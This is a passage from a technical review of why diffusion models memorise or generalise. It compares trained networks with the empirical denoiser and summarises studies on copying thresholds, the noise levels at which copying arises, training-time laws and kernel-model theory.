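where $b$ depends only on $n$, $q$ and $\delta$. They applied it to 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over 20 of these, the bound guarantees a weight above 0.95, with probability 0.95, up to $\sigma$ = 2.25. This is four and a half times the standard deviation of the pixels. A companion bound guarantees a weight below 0.6 only from $\sigma$ = 22.54 upwards, so the change happens somewhere between these levels.

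The first bound also gives a rough estimate of the images' effective dimension. For these settings $b$ is about 9.8, so the nearest neighbour of an average image is about 22 units away. Two random images with independent pixels of the same variance would be 39 units apart, and with so many coordinates even the nearest of 1,000 would be almost that far away. The real neighbours are closer because images have structure. A normal distribution with the same total variance, spread evenly over roughly 20 directions, would have neighbours at about the same distance as the real ones.

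Twenty dimensions are far fewer than 3,072, but still too many for 50,000 examples to close the gap. The collapse threshold for that many examples is $\sigma$ = 4.4 under the formula for a flat surface. Lowering it to 0.5, where noise and image are equally strong, would take about $10^{22}$ examples, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about $10^{36}$. The figure of 20 is only a rough equivalent, since photographs are neither normally distributed nor evenly spread, and a larger sample might suggest a different number. But it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion, because even with five dimensions the threshold for 50,000 examples would be $\sigma$ = 1.4.

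Dodson and colleagues compared the empirical denoiser built from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on 50,000. At high noise, the two had similar losses on training and test images. At intermediate noise, the empirical denoiser's training loss was close to zero and its test loss was large, while the network's training and test losses stayed close together. The gap between the empirical denoiser's losses suggests that 1,000 images are too few to cover the surface of plausible photographs.

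The threshold depends on the logarithm of $n$, so using more than 1,000 images lowers it slowly. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 lowers it by about 20% if the data have hundreds of equally strong directions, and by about 30% if they have twenty. Li and colleagues' sampler used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and still returned noisy training images, and Hunt and colleagues cite many experiments in which the empirical denoiser fails on realistic data. With five billion images of this size, the predicted threshold would be 4.1 for independent pixels and 2.1 for twenty directions, so collapse would still begin while the noise was several times stronger than the image.

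## Where trained networks fall between the two denoisers

The empirical denoiser would copy its training photographs even if there were five billion of them. Trained networks stop copying at much smaller training set sizes, which two studies from 2023 identified.

### Larger training sets, fewer copies

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained denoisers on sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 face photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. Each denoiser was a 7.6-million-parameter U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. It was trained on every noise level up to a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white.

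With 1 or 10 training faces, the network's error on new faces was large and the same at every noise level, as the empirical denoiser's is once its weights have collapsed. On the training faces, the network's squared error fell in proportion to $\sigma^2$, whereas the empirical denoiser built from a single face has no training error. The network could not match it exactly, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues had removed all additive constants from the layers. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so it cannot return one fixed face for every input.

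As the training set grew, the training error generally rose and the error on new faces fell. At 100,000 faces, the two were essentially equal at all noise levels. This network must therefore be far from the empirical denoiser at noise levels where the empirical denoiser's training loss is close to zero. The equal errors don't show how close the network is to the ideal denoiser, since a denoiser that always returned the average face would also have equal errors.

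For a stronger test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed near-duplicates, split the faces into two non-overlapping sets, and trained a network on each. They then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 images per set, each network returned its own training faces. With 1,000, the outputs resembled a training face with some regions distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set, although one pair of sampling paths separated about halfway and ended at different faces. The result also held for photographs of bedrooms and for a smaller network with 700,000 parameters. For bedrooms of 32 × 32 pixels, 20,000 images per network were enough to produce nearly identical outputs.

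Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as this near-independence from the particular training examples, whatever error the two networks may share.

They also measured how many images a network needs before its training and test errors nearly meet. This number rose with image size, but not in proportion to it, and it rose by far fewer images between 80 × 80 and 160 × 160 pixels than between 40 × 40 and 80 × 80. For the empirical denoiser, the number of examples needed to close the test-loss gap grows exponentially with the dimension.

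### Counting copies with a ratio of distances

In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) counted copies directly. They used a ratio test that Yoon and colleagues had introduced the same year and that Dodson and colleagues later adopted. A generated image counts as a copy if $d_1 < \tfrac{1}{3}\, d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are its distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images.

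A fixed limit on $d_1$ would work badly, because two plain images can be close together without either being a copy of the other, while two busy images are rarely close. The factor of one third is a rule of thumb that, according to Gu and colleagues, agrees well with human judgement. If a denoiser's output is a weighted average of two training images, with no third image nearby, the output counts as a copy when one of the two has more than three quarters of the posterior weight.

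New images almost never meet this condition by chance. If the training examples are spread evenly around a new example in $k$ dimensions, $(d_1/d_2)^k$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the probability of a false positive is $3^{-k}$, which is one in three for one dimension and about one in 3.5 billion for twenty. False negatives are the greater problem. If the training set contains the same image twice, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal for a copy of that image, so the test misses even a perfect copy. It is also likely to miss collages, such as the bedrooms that one of Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks assembled from patches of its 100 training images.

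Gu and colleagues trained the network of Karras and colleagues on subsets of CIFAR-10 and checked 10,000 generated images from each trained network for copies of training images. With all 50,000 training images, they found no copies at any point in training. The share of copies stayed close to zero with 20,000 or 10,000 images and became noticeable with 5,000 or 2,000. When they trained ten times as long, more than 90% of the outputs were copies with 1,000 training images, but with 5,000 training images the network still failed to reproduce a large portion of those images.

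To compare set-ups, Gu and colleagues record the largest training set at which at least 90% of the outputs are copies of training images. It was about 1,000 images at the full 32 × 32 pixels, slightly more than 4,000 at 16 × 16, and about 8,000 at 8 × 8. The same network can copy more small images because they are easier to store. The exact minimiser copies at every training-set size, so this limit depends on the network and its training. It is roughly the largest set on which the network still behaves like the empirical denoiser.

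Copying depends on more than the size of the training set, though. When Gu and colleagues gave the training images random labels and supplied these to the network as a second input, more than 65% of its outputs were copies, even with all 50,000 images. The labels probably had this effect because they divided one large training set into many small ones.

### The noise levels at which copying arises

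Dodson and colleagues looked at the same transition one noise level at a time. They compared the empirical denoiser built from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network trained on the same 1,000 images, and the network trained on 50,000. At high noise, all three had similar losses. At intermediate noise, the 1,000-image network had a train-test gap, as the empirical denoiser did, while the 50,000-image network had almost none. At low noise, the 1,000-image network denoised new images quite differently from the empirical denoiser, although it generated copies of its training images.

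They then applied the ratio test to single denoising steps on noisy test images. The 50,000-image network never produced a copy, whereas almost all of the empirical denoiser's outputs are copies below $\sigma$ = 0.3. The 1,000-image network produced copies between about $\sigma$ = 0.6 and 12. The share of copies peaked at about 26% between $\sigma$ = 1.1 and 5.3 and fell to almost zero at very low noise.

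In full sampling, by contrast, 92.2% of this network's outputs were copies. The two figures differ because a noisy test image still contains traces of the new image, which draw the estimate away from the training set, whereas a sampling path starts from pure noise. Once the network has moved the path towards a training image, the next input looks more like a noisy copy of that image, so the next estimate is likely to be even closer to it.

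To find out which noise levels decide the outcome, Dodson and colleagues exchanged the two networks during part of the sampling process. The percentages are the shares of copies among 256 generated images:

| Noise levels at which the other network takes over | 1,000-image network otherwise | 50,000-image network otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
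| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Swapping the networks completely reverses the result in the middle range and changes almost nothing elsewhere. The difference between 91.0% and 93.0% is five images, which is small enough to be due to chance. An appendix gives the middle range as 0.06 to 5.3, which is the same seven sampling steps shifted down by one, but the conclusion holds for either range.

The two ends of the noise range matter little. At high noise the networks' outputs match, so swapping the networks has no effect. By $\sigma$ = 0.14 the image is largely determined, and any good denoiser leaves an almost clean image almost unchanged, whether or not that image is a copy.

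Noisy copies of a training image lie in a thin shell around it, so a network almost never trains on inputs outside these shells. Dodson and colleagues measured how concentrated the posterior weights are and how often a noisy *new* image falls inside one of the shells, which they call coverage. At low noise, the empirical denoiser returns single training images, but the shells are so small that they contain hardly any noisy new images. At high noise, the shells contain nearly all noisy new images, but the empirical denoiser returns a harmless average inside them. At noise levels in between, which they call a danger zone, coverage is still high and the weights are already concentrated. A network that fits its training data there learns to return single training images for inputs that new images can also produce.

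Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the nearest neighbour of an average image is about 22 units away. A noisy version of a new image therefore has an average squared distance of $3{,}072\,\sigma^2 + 22^2$ from its nearest training image, compared with $3{,}072\,\sigma^2$ for a noisy copy of that training image. The shells that Dodson and colleagues use extend about 4% beyond their typical radius. By this rough calculation, a noisy new image typically lies outside the shells once $\sigma$ drops below about 1.4.

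If copying arises in the danger zone, leaving this zone out of training should reduce it. Dodson and colleagues tested this on 2,000 photographs of cars. With standard training, 78.8% of generated images were copies, and omitting all noise levels from 1 to 5 reduced this to 0.7%. Image quality also improved, with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) falling from 3.72 to 2.35. FID compares generated and real images through the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts, and lower is better. On 1,024 grey-scale faces, leaving out a similar range reduced copying from 75% to 9%. The sampler still passes through the omitted noise levels, so the network's output there must depend on what it learned at the levels on either side.

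### How far networks stay above the lowest training loss

Subtracting the empirical denoiser's training loss from a network's gives the mean squared distance between their outputs. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the empirical denoiser's loss for CIFAR-10 and for 64 × 64 images from FFHQ (faces) and ImageNet (varied photographs). The paper calls this the optimal loss, meaning the lowest that any model can reach. Because the paper averages over the training set, the empirical denoiser is the model that reaches this minimum. The ideal denoiser's loss on photographs is unknown, but on average it is higher than this minimum.

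Their calculation starts from

$$L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|D_{\text{emp}}(y)\|^2 .$$

The first term takes one pass through the data. The second requires the posterior weights of all $n$ images for every noisy input, and a stable average takes two or three times $n$ inputs, so the computation grows with $n^2$. For large datasets, Xu and colleagues use random subsets of $L$ images instead of the full set. A random subset usually leaves out the image that the noisy input was made from, which at low noise should have nearly all the weight. Always including that image makes the estimated loss too low, because too few other images share the weight, so they divide its weight by a constant. A constant of about $4n/L$ worked best. On CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, the corrected estimate stayed very close to the full calculation.

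On all three datasets, the minimum was close to zero up to a critical noise level and then rose towards the variance of the data. The critical level was lowest for CIFAR-10, whose images are the smallest. Of the two datasets with larger images, ImageNet has more examples and had the lower critical level. Both comparisons agree with the theory, in which the collapse threshold rises with the total variance and falls slowly with the number of examples.

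Xu and colleagues then compared this minimum with the training losses of several well-known kinds of diffusion model on CIFAR-10. For most of the models, the gap between the loss and the minimum was largest where $\ln\sigma$ is between −2 and 2 ($\sigma$ between 0.14 and 7.4). Dodson and colleagues found that whether a sampler copies training images depends on almost the same range of noise levels. A network trained on all 50,000 images therefore differs most from the empirical denoiser at the noise levels where imitating it would be most harmful.

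A closer fit did not always go with better images. Among four models that fitted high noise well, those closer to the minimum around the critical noise level had *worse* FID scores. A closer fit went with better scores only at lower noise. Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern, which rests on only four models, as a trade-off between noise levels, because one network has limited capacity to fit them all. Another possible reason is that the empirical denoiser departs from the ideal one near the critical level, so getting closer to the empirical denoiser no longer helps. But the two denoisers differ even more at lower noise, where a closer fit went with better scores. Perhaps the networks' errors there are still so large that any reduction brings them closer to both denoisers. The pattern was useful in practice. A training schedule that puts more effort into noise levels below the critical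 one improved the FID of a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 from 2.24 to 2.03.

Xu and colleagues also trained models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters on ImageNet. The training loss followed a power law in the amount of computation more closely after they subtracted the minimum possible loss. Networks trained with more computation therefore get closer to the empirical denoiser on noisy training images at a fairly predictable rate. Xu and colleagues use the minimum as a reference point and warn against treating it as a target, since reaching it may mean overfitting.

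### Close to the empirical denoiser on training images, far from it elsewhere

The training loss covers only noisy copies of training images, but a sampler may visit other inputs. In *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the two kinds of input separately. They trained four sizes of one transformer-based model on ImageNet and compared each model's score with that of the empirical denoiser. Larger models were closer to the empirical score on noisy training images, but further from it on the inputs that sampling reaches outside the shells. The paper's title refers to this pattern.

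Sampling does leave the shells. Song and colleagues divided the distance between a sampler's current state and a training image by $\sigma\sqrt d$, the typical length of the noise. For a noisy copy of a training image, this ratio is very close to 1. During sampling with the largest model, even the training image that best fitted the shell condition soon had a ratio clearly above 1. This is what we should expect of a sampler on its way to a new image. If that image is a distance $\Delta$ from its nearest training image, the ratio is about

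$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\Delta^2}{d\,\sigma^2}},$$

which grows as the noise falls.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues added noise to a training image and had the largest model remove it step by step. On their time scale, where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise, the model returned the original image from all starting times below 0.8. For the common linear mixture of image and noise, 0.8 corresponds to $\sigma$ = 4, or four times as much noise as image. Starting times near 0.8 are informative because that much noise destroys the fine detail, so a model that restores it must have learned it in training. With little noise, any good denoiser would recover the image, even one that had never seen it.

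Song and colleagues conclude that underfitting does not occur on noisy training images, but other measurements suggest a weaker claim. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network had the same error on its 100,000 training faces as on new ones, and Xu and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 models whose loss was well above the minimum at intermediate noise. How closely a network matches the empirical denoiser on its training images evidently depends on the network, the dataset and the noise level. The contrast between the two kinds of input can hold without a perfect match.

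To test whether this contrast matters for generating new images, Song and colleagues kept the target function fixed and varied the training inputs, though the same images normally determine both. They trained networks to reproduce the outputs of an empirical denoiser built from a small subset of ImageNet, using noisy inputs drawn either from that subset or from a much larger one that contained it. Networks that received inputs only from the small subset generated new images, while those that received inputs from the larger subset copied existing images. The result did not depend on the architecture. Ordinary training gives a network no useful guidance on most of the inputs that sampling will visit, and in this experiment networks generated new images only when this was still the case.

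Dodson and colleagues prove a related theorem for low noise. Below about $\sigma = 0.2$, the shells around CIFAR-10 images no longer overlap. If the noise is confined to the shells, infinitely many denoisers reach the minimum training loss, because their outputs outside the shells do not affect this loss. Gaussian noise can reach every point, so the exact minimiser is still unique in theory. But inputs outside the shells are so rare that a finite training run practically never includes them.

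Song and colleagues also found this pattern with Gaussian data, so the complexity of photographs does not fully explain it. The ideal score for Gaussian data is a linear function, which a network could in principle have fitted everywhere.

### Do the losses predict what a model generates?

If sampling leaves the region that the training loss covers, two models with the same training loss can generate very different images. Song and colleagues give the example of REPA, a training method that aligns a diffusion model's internal features with those of a pretrained image-recognition network. REPA improves FID substantially. It hardly changes the model's output on noisy training images, but it greatly changes the output on the inputs the model receives during sampling. Architecture has a similar effect. At equal training loss, models with more convolutional layers had better FID scores than transformers.

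A comparison of training and test losses contains more information, but it does not predict copying reliably either. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured the train-test gap as a fraction of the training loss,

$$G(\sigma) = \frac{L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D) - L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D)}{L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D)} .$$

The experiments used models from Karras and colleagues' line of work on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 8,192 images at each of 64 noise levels. The gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets, and it was largest at intermediate noise levels. After long enough training, the test loss at these levels began to rise while the training loss kept falling. This is ordinary overfitting, and it occurs in models that generate excellent images.

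Kaiser and Kollmann reproduce the shape of the gap with points on a circle. They replace the network with the exact denoiser for training points blurred with standard deviation $\delta$, which belongs to the family of Gaussian-mixture denoisers that Buchanan and colleagues study. A larger $\delta$ gives a smaller gap. The gap disappears at very high noise, where the denoiser returns the mean for both training and test points, and at very low noise, where it returns its input. The model is less convincing as an explanation of how networks generate new images, because a sampler with this denoiser only produces training points plus noise.

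Kaiser and Kollmann also compared the model's estimate of the final image at each sampling step with training images and held-out images of the same class, using the features of an image-recognition network. The estimates were on average more similar to the training images, and increasingly so with longer training and larger models. However, their similarity to the held-out images did not decrease in any setting they tested, even though the denoising loss on held-out images eventually got worse. They did not count copies, and they leave open how the greater similarity to training images relates to copying. Gu and colleagues did count copies, and found none at any point while training the same kind of network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. A growing train-test gap is therefore compatible with no detectable copying.

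Conversely, the test loss can still be improving when the generated images are already moving unusually close to the training set. Kaiser and Kollmann cite work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which this happened.

Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the word "generalisation" conflates two properties. *Novelty* is the ability to generate samples that are not copies of training data. *Fidelity* is the quality of the samples and how accurately their distribution matches the true one. A model must have both to generalise, which rules out a model that outputs pure noise, despite its perfect novelty, and a model that outputs training images, despite its high fidelity.

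In one set of experiments, U-Nets trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images were evaluated for copying and fidelity during training. An output counted as a copy if its cosine similarity to some training image exceeded 0.6 in a feature space designed for finding copied images. Fidelity was measured with FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points by projecting both onto many lines. Both distances were calculated separately against the training images and against test images.

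The two versions stayed nearly equal throughout training, even while a model trained on 2,048 images went from generating new pictures to copying. Marion and Wu explain this with the triangle inequality. For generated images $G$ and a distance $W$ between distributions,

$$\big| W(G, \text{train}) - W(G, \text{test}) \big| \le W(\text{train}, \text{test}),$$

and the right-hand side is small because both sets are samples from the same source. No generator can make the two distances differ by more than that, whether it copies or not. A sampler with the empirical denoiser is the extreme case. It outputs the training photographs, so these measures rate it about as highly as real photographs, although its test loss is far higher than that of a well-trained network. Gu and colleagues likewise observed that FID is close to its best value when a model copies a large part of its training set.

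The change does show up in the test loss. Marion and Wu date the onset of copying to the point in training when the test loss separates from the training loss, which comes later in proportion to the size of the training set. This criterion works well for small datasets, where copies appear soon after the separation. Kaiser and Kollmann's results suggest that it works less well for large ones, where the two losses can separate without detectable copying. The test loss is also a poor measure of fidelity, because it correlates only weakly with how good the images look.

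During training, both fidelity distances fell, rose and fell again, against the training images as well as the test images. Marion and Wu had expected them to fall until copying began and then rise. So for part of the training run, the model had a low training loss but generated images whose distribution was far from the true one. Marion and Wu suspected that the model was learning coarse and fine features at different speeds, but separating the losses by noise level revealed no meaningful pattern. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

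## How training time and learning rate keep a network from copying

The same network can generate new images early in a training run and copies of training images later. A network can therefore be large enough to represent the empirical denoiser and still be far from it when training stops.

### Good images first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when each stage begins. They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, in greyscale at 32 × 32 pixels. At various points in training, they generated 10,000 images, computed their FID against test images, and counted copies with the ratio test.

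FID reached its lowest value after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images $n$. Copies appeared only after about $300n$ steps, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 faces, three times as many as good images take, and nearly 10 million for 32,768 faces. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 faces would start copying before its images were good.

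At a noise level of about $\sigma$ = 0.14, the training and test losses were nearly identical at first. The number of steps before they separated was also proportional to $n$. The test loss then rose while the training loss kept falling. This separation always came somewhat before the first copies, so a network must overfit for a while before it starts copying training images.

Larger training sets delay copying in proportion to their size, even when the network sees each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by training with the whole dataset in every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images the same number of times. With only 512 images per step, a network sees each image less often when the set is larger, which could by itself explain the delay. In that setup, $300n$ steps on $n$ images amount to about 150,000 passes through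 the data for any set of at least 512 images.

Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width so that the number of parameters ran from 260,000 to 16 million, and wider networks were faster at both stages. Except in the narrowest network, doubling the width roughly halved both times, which left their ratio unchanged.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same linear law with much larger networks and several kinds of data. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones. The network trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, just before it began to copy.

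That run ended after 16 steps per training image, far fewer than the 300 in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, so the constant in the law depends on the network and the optimiser. The proportionality to $n$ is more robust. Favero and colleagues also observed it when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and when they trained a 165-million-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked characters.

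### Fast and slow directions

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two times with a random-feature network, which is simple enough to analyse. It has two layers, and training changes only the second:

$$s_A(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\, A\, \varphi\!\Big(\frac{W y}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The matrix $W$ is random and stays fixed, $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each of the $p$ features, and the matrix $A$ holds the trained weights. The output is linear in $A$, so the training loss is quadratic in $A$. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the error along each of a set of independent directions exponentially, at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue (the curvature of the loss along it).

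They calculate the eigenvalues at one noise level, for $n$, $d$ and $p$ that grow in proportion. When there are many more features than examples, and many more examples than coordinates, the directions form three groups:

| Directions | Number | Time to fit | Effect of fitting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $d$ | Independent of $n$ | Training and test loss fall together |
| Slow | $n$ | Proportional to $n/d$ | Training loss falls, test loss rises |
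| Irrelevant | $p - n - d$ | – | None |

In one example with 100 coordinates, 800 training examples and 6,400 features, there are 100 fast directions, 800 slow ones and 5,500 that do not matter. The fast directions depend only on the covariance of the data, which is the same for every training set from the same source, while the slow ones depend on the particular examples. If training stops between the two times, the network has learned what all these training sets have in common but little that is specific to its own training set.

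Favero and colleagues give a more general argument for the factor $n$. At low noise, the ideal denoiser returns an input near $x_i$ almost unchanged, while the empirical denoiser returns $x_i$ itself. To go from the ideal denoiser to the empirical one, a network must add a separate correction around each training example, pointing towards it. Each correction affects only the noisy copies of one example, which are $1/n$ of the training inputs, so it contributes only $1/n$ of the loss and the gradient that builds it is correspondingly weak.

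This also explains why the number of repetitions does not matter. With batches of $b$ examples, each example appears in a fraction $b/n$ of the steps and supplies $1/b$ of the gradient in those steps, so its average contribution per step is $1/n$ whatever the batch size. Favero and colleagues found that copying began at nearly the same training time with small batches as with full batches. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, changed that time only by a constant factor.

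They make the argument precise for kernel regression, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. The time needed to fit the corrections is at least of the order

$$\frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is. It is 1 for the kernel of a standard wide network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) and 2 for random features. Halving the noise level therefore doubles or quadruples the time. This fits Dodson and colleagues' finding that a network trained on 1,000 images still differed from the empirical denoiser at low noise, although it generated copies.

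The result is a lower bound on the time to fit the corrections and does not predict when samples become copies. Simulations with small networks nevertheless showed the predicted dependence on both $n$ and $\sigma$, even when the weights moved far enough for the kernel description to fail.

### Before copying starts, samples may be new but wrong

If training stops before copying begins, the network produces new outputs, but they may not follow the true distribution. Favero and colleagues tested this with an artificial grammar in which the correct answers are known. Each symbol expands into two others by one of several randomly chosen rules, and repeating this for a fixed number of levels produces a string. A string is valid if it obeys the rules at every level.

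One of their grammars has 16 symbols, four rules per symbol and three levels, which allow 262,144 valid strings of eight symbols. Learning all the rules takes about 4,096 training strings. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only by copying. With 4,096 or 16,384 training strings, the share of invalid outputs fell below 15% before the network began copying.

Learning a second grammar, with five levels, required roughly 10,000 training strings, but the network received only 1,024. It learned the rules for neighbouring symbols but never those that span the whole string, so its outputs became globally consistent only once they were copies of training strings.

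Two networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings from this grammar gave nearly the same outputs until copying began, although neither had learned the deeper rules. Two networks that Favero and colleagues trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces also generated nearly identical pictures before copying, but some of the faces were inconsistent. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as agreement between independently trained networks, but these results show that such networks can agree and still share a large error.

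### Three phases in an exactly solvable model

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues follow the whole training run of a kernel model, from its first step to the empirical denoiser. They fit a separate model at each noise level, with $n$ proportional to the dimension $d$. The kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, is a fixed function $h$ of their inner product:

$$K(y, y') = h\!\Big(\frac{\langle y, y'\rangle}{d}\Big).$$

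Models in this class can copy. With a suitable $h$ and unlimited training, the model converges to the empirical denoiser on the training data.

In high dimension, two noisy inputs from different examples are nearly at right angles, so their scaled inner product is close to zero, where $h$ is nearly linear. The curvature of $h$ matters only between noisy copies of the same example, whose inner product is much larger. The trained model therefore splits into a linear function that acts on every input and a bump around each training example that has no effect elsewhere.

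For standard normal data and $\sigma$ = 0.5, the losses per coordinate develop as follows:

| Training time | Output on a new input | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The input itself | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Proportional to $d$ | The input, shrunk according to the learned covariance | Falling | Between 0.20 and 0.25 at its lowest |
| A higher power of $d$ | The mean of the data | Near 0 | 1 |
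| Longer than any power of $d$ | A single training example | Near 0 | 2 |

In the first phase, the linear part learns the covariance of the data, starting with the directions of greatest variance. The test loss reaches its minimum after a time proportional to $d$.

The bumps form over a time proportional to $n$, and sooner if $h$ is more strongly curved. Their effect on the linear part is surprising. Suppose that near the training example $x_i$ the model returns $a y + c_i$, where the factor $a$ is the same for all inputs and $c_i$ is the height of the bump. For a noisy copy $y = x_i + \sigma z$, the error is

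$$(a - 1)\,x_i + c_i + a \sigma z .$$

A bump of height $c_i = (1-a)x_i$ removes the error in the signal but not the noise term $a\sigma z$, which vanishes only if $a = 0$. So as the bumps grow, training pushes the linear part to zero, and the bumps then produce the network's entire output.

The model is then nearly perfect on training images. No bump is active on a new image, so the model returns the mean of the data, and its test loss equals the variance. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the test loss stays on this plateau for training times up to a high power of $d$. The plateau is harmless at high noise, where the ideal denoiser also returns nearly the mean, but at $\sigma$ = 0.5 the plateau loss is five times the ideal loss.

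The model matches the empirical denoiser on new inputs too, but only after training for longer than any power of $d$. The plateau then doubles, because the model returns an unrelated training example instead of the mean.

### Neither copies nor faithful samples

During the middle phase, the training loss is nearly zero, but the sampler does not return training images. A sampling path starts from random noise, which in high dimension is nearly orthogonal to every training example. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the path stays nearly orthogonal to all of them until it ends, so it never reaches a bump, and the sampler behaves as if the model had only its linear part.

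A linear denoiser applied to Gaussian noise can produce only Gaussian samples. The samples are therefore new, but they capture only the covariance of the data. If the data formed two separate clusters, the samples would form a single cloud.

Longer training also distorts the covariance. In the limit where the denoiser returns the data mean (taken here as zero) at every noise level, the sampling equation becomes $dy/d\sigma = y/\sigma$. Its solution is proportional to $\sigma$, so every path shrinks to the data mean. The proof for sampling covers training times only slightly longer than $d$, up to about $d^{7/6}$, but this range includes models whose training loss tends to zero. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect the result to hold for longer times.

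In this model, a lower test loss also does not always mean better samples. One test, with 800 Gaussian examples in 720 dimensions, compared several schedules for how long to train at each noise level. When the sampler stopped early, a schedule with a higher test loss came slightly closer to the true distribution in KL divergence than the schedule that minimised the test loss at every noise level.

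The theory supports the idea that a network can overfit without copying, as Kaiser and Kollmann observed in image models. But those models generated excellent photographs, while the kernel model generates only Gaussian noise with a learned covariance. A kernel's measure of similarity is fixed before training, whereas an ordinary network learns features of the data and has convolution or attention built in. The theory also assumes that the data vary in a number of directions proportional to $d$ and that a separate model is trained for each noise level, while practical models use one network for all of them.

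In the kernel model, overfitting begins after a time proportional to $n$, but the time until copying grows faster than any power of the dimension. In the U-Nets of Bonnaire and colleagues and of Favero and colleagues, by contrast, copying also began after a time proportional to $n$, soon after the losses separated. The long phase between overfitting and copying may therefore be a property of kernels in high dimension rather than of diffusion models in general.

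### Large learning rates

In these accounts, a network would reach the empirical denoiser if it trained for long enough. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taking a Big Step* that a network trained with a large learning rate may never settle there. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. Near a minimum of the loss, along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the optimiser moves away from the minimum. It can therefore settle only at minima that are flat enough for its learning rate.

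At low noise, the empirical denoiser corresponds to a sharp minimum of the training loss because its score bends abruptly between training examples. With training points −1 and +1 and $\sigma$ = 0.1, the slope of the score is about −100 at each point and 9,900 halfway between them. Wu and colleagues prove that if a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units fits a function with bends like these on one-dimensional data, the loss has high curvature in the network's weights.

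They prove that at low enough noise, if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $\sigma^2$, every stable minimum has a training loss at least a fixed amount above the smallest possible one. Any fixed learning rate exceeds this threshold once the noise is low enough. The proof also works for gradient descent without random batches, so the effect comes from the step size, not from noise in the gradient.

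The guaranteed difference is extremely small, however. It contains the factor $1/(2^{36} A^4 \sigma^4)$, where $A$ is a cap on the network's output weights. To ensure that the network can represent the empirical score, Wu and colleagues suggest a cap proportional to $\sigma^{-6}$. With this cap, the guaranteed difference shrinks as $\sigma^{20}$. The theorem then rules out exact convergence, but a network could differ from the empirical denoiser by the guaranteed amount and still be close enough to it to copy.

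Their experiments show a much larger effect than the theorem guarantees. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 10 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, using proportionally more passes for smaller learning rates. Generated points lay close to the training points at a learning rate of 0.05, but spread out roughly as the true distribution does at a learning rate of 2. The network trained at the larger rate had apparently learned a nearly linear score, which generates a Gaussian fitted to the training data. A Gaussian suits normally distributed data, but Wu and colleagues do not claim that larger learning rates improve samples in general.

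A large learning rate does not explain why copying disappears as the training set grows. The threshold in the theorem is proportional to $\sigma^2/(n^2\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between two training points. For points spread uniformly over an interval, $\Delta$ is of order $1/n^2$, so $n$ cancels out of the threshold. Wu and colleagues list the effect of sample size as an open question. Bonnaire and colleagues object that networks pass from copying to generalising even when the learning rate and the other proposed safeguards stay in place throughout, and conclude that the main cause is something else.

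### Does randomness in the training target matter?

The empirical denoiser averages over the training images that could have produced $y$, but the target in each training step is the one image used to make $y$. If several images could have produced $y$, the target varies randomly around the average that the network should learn.

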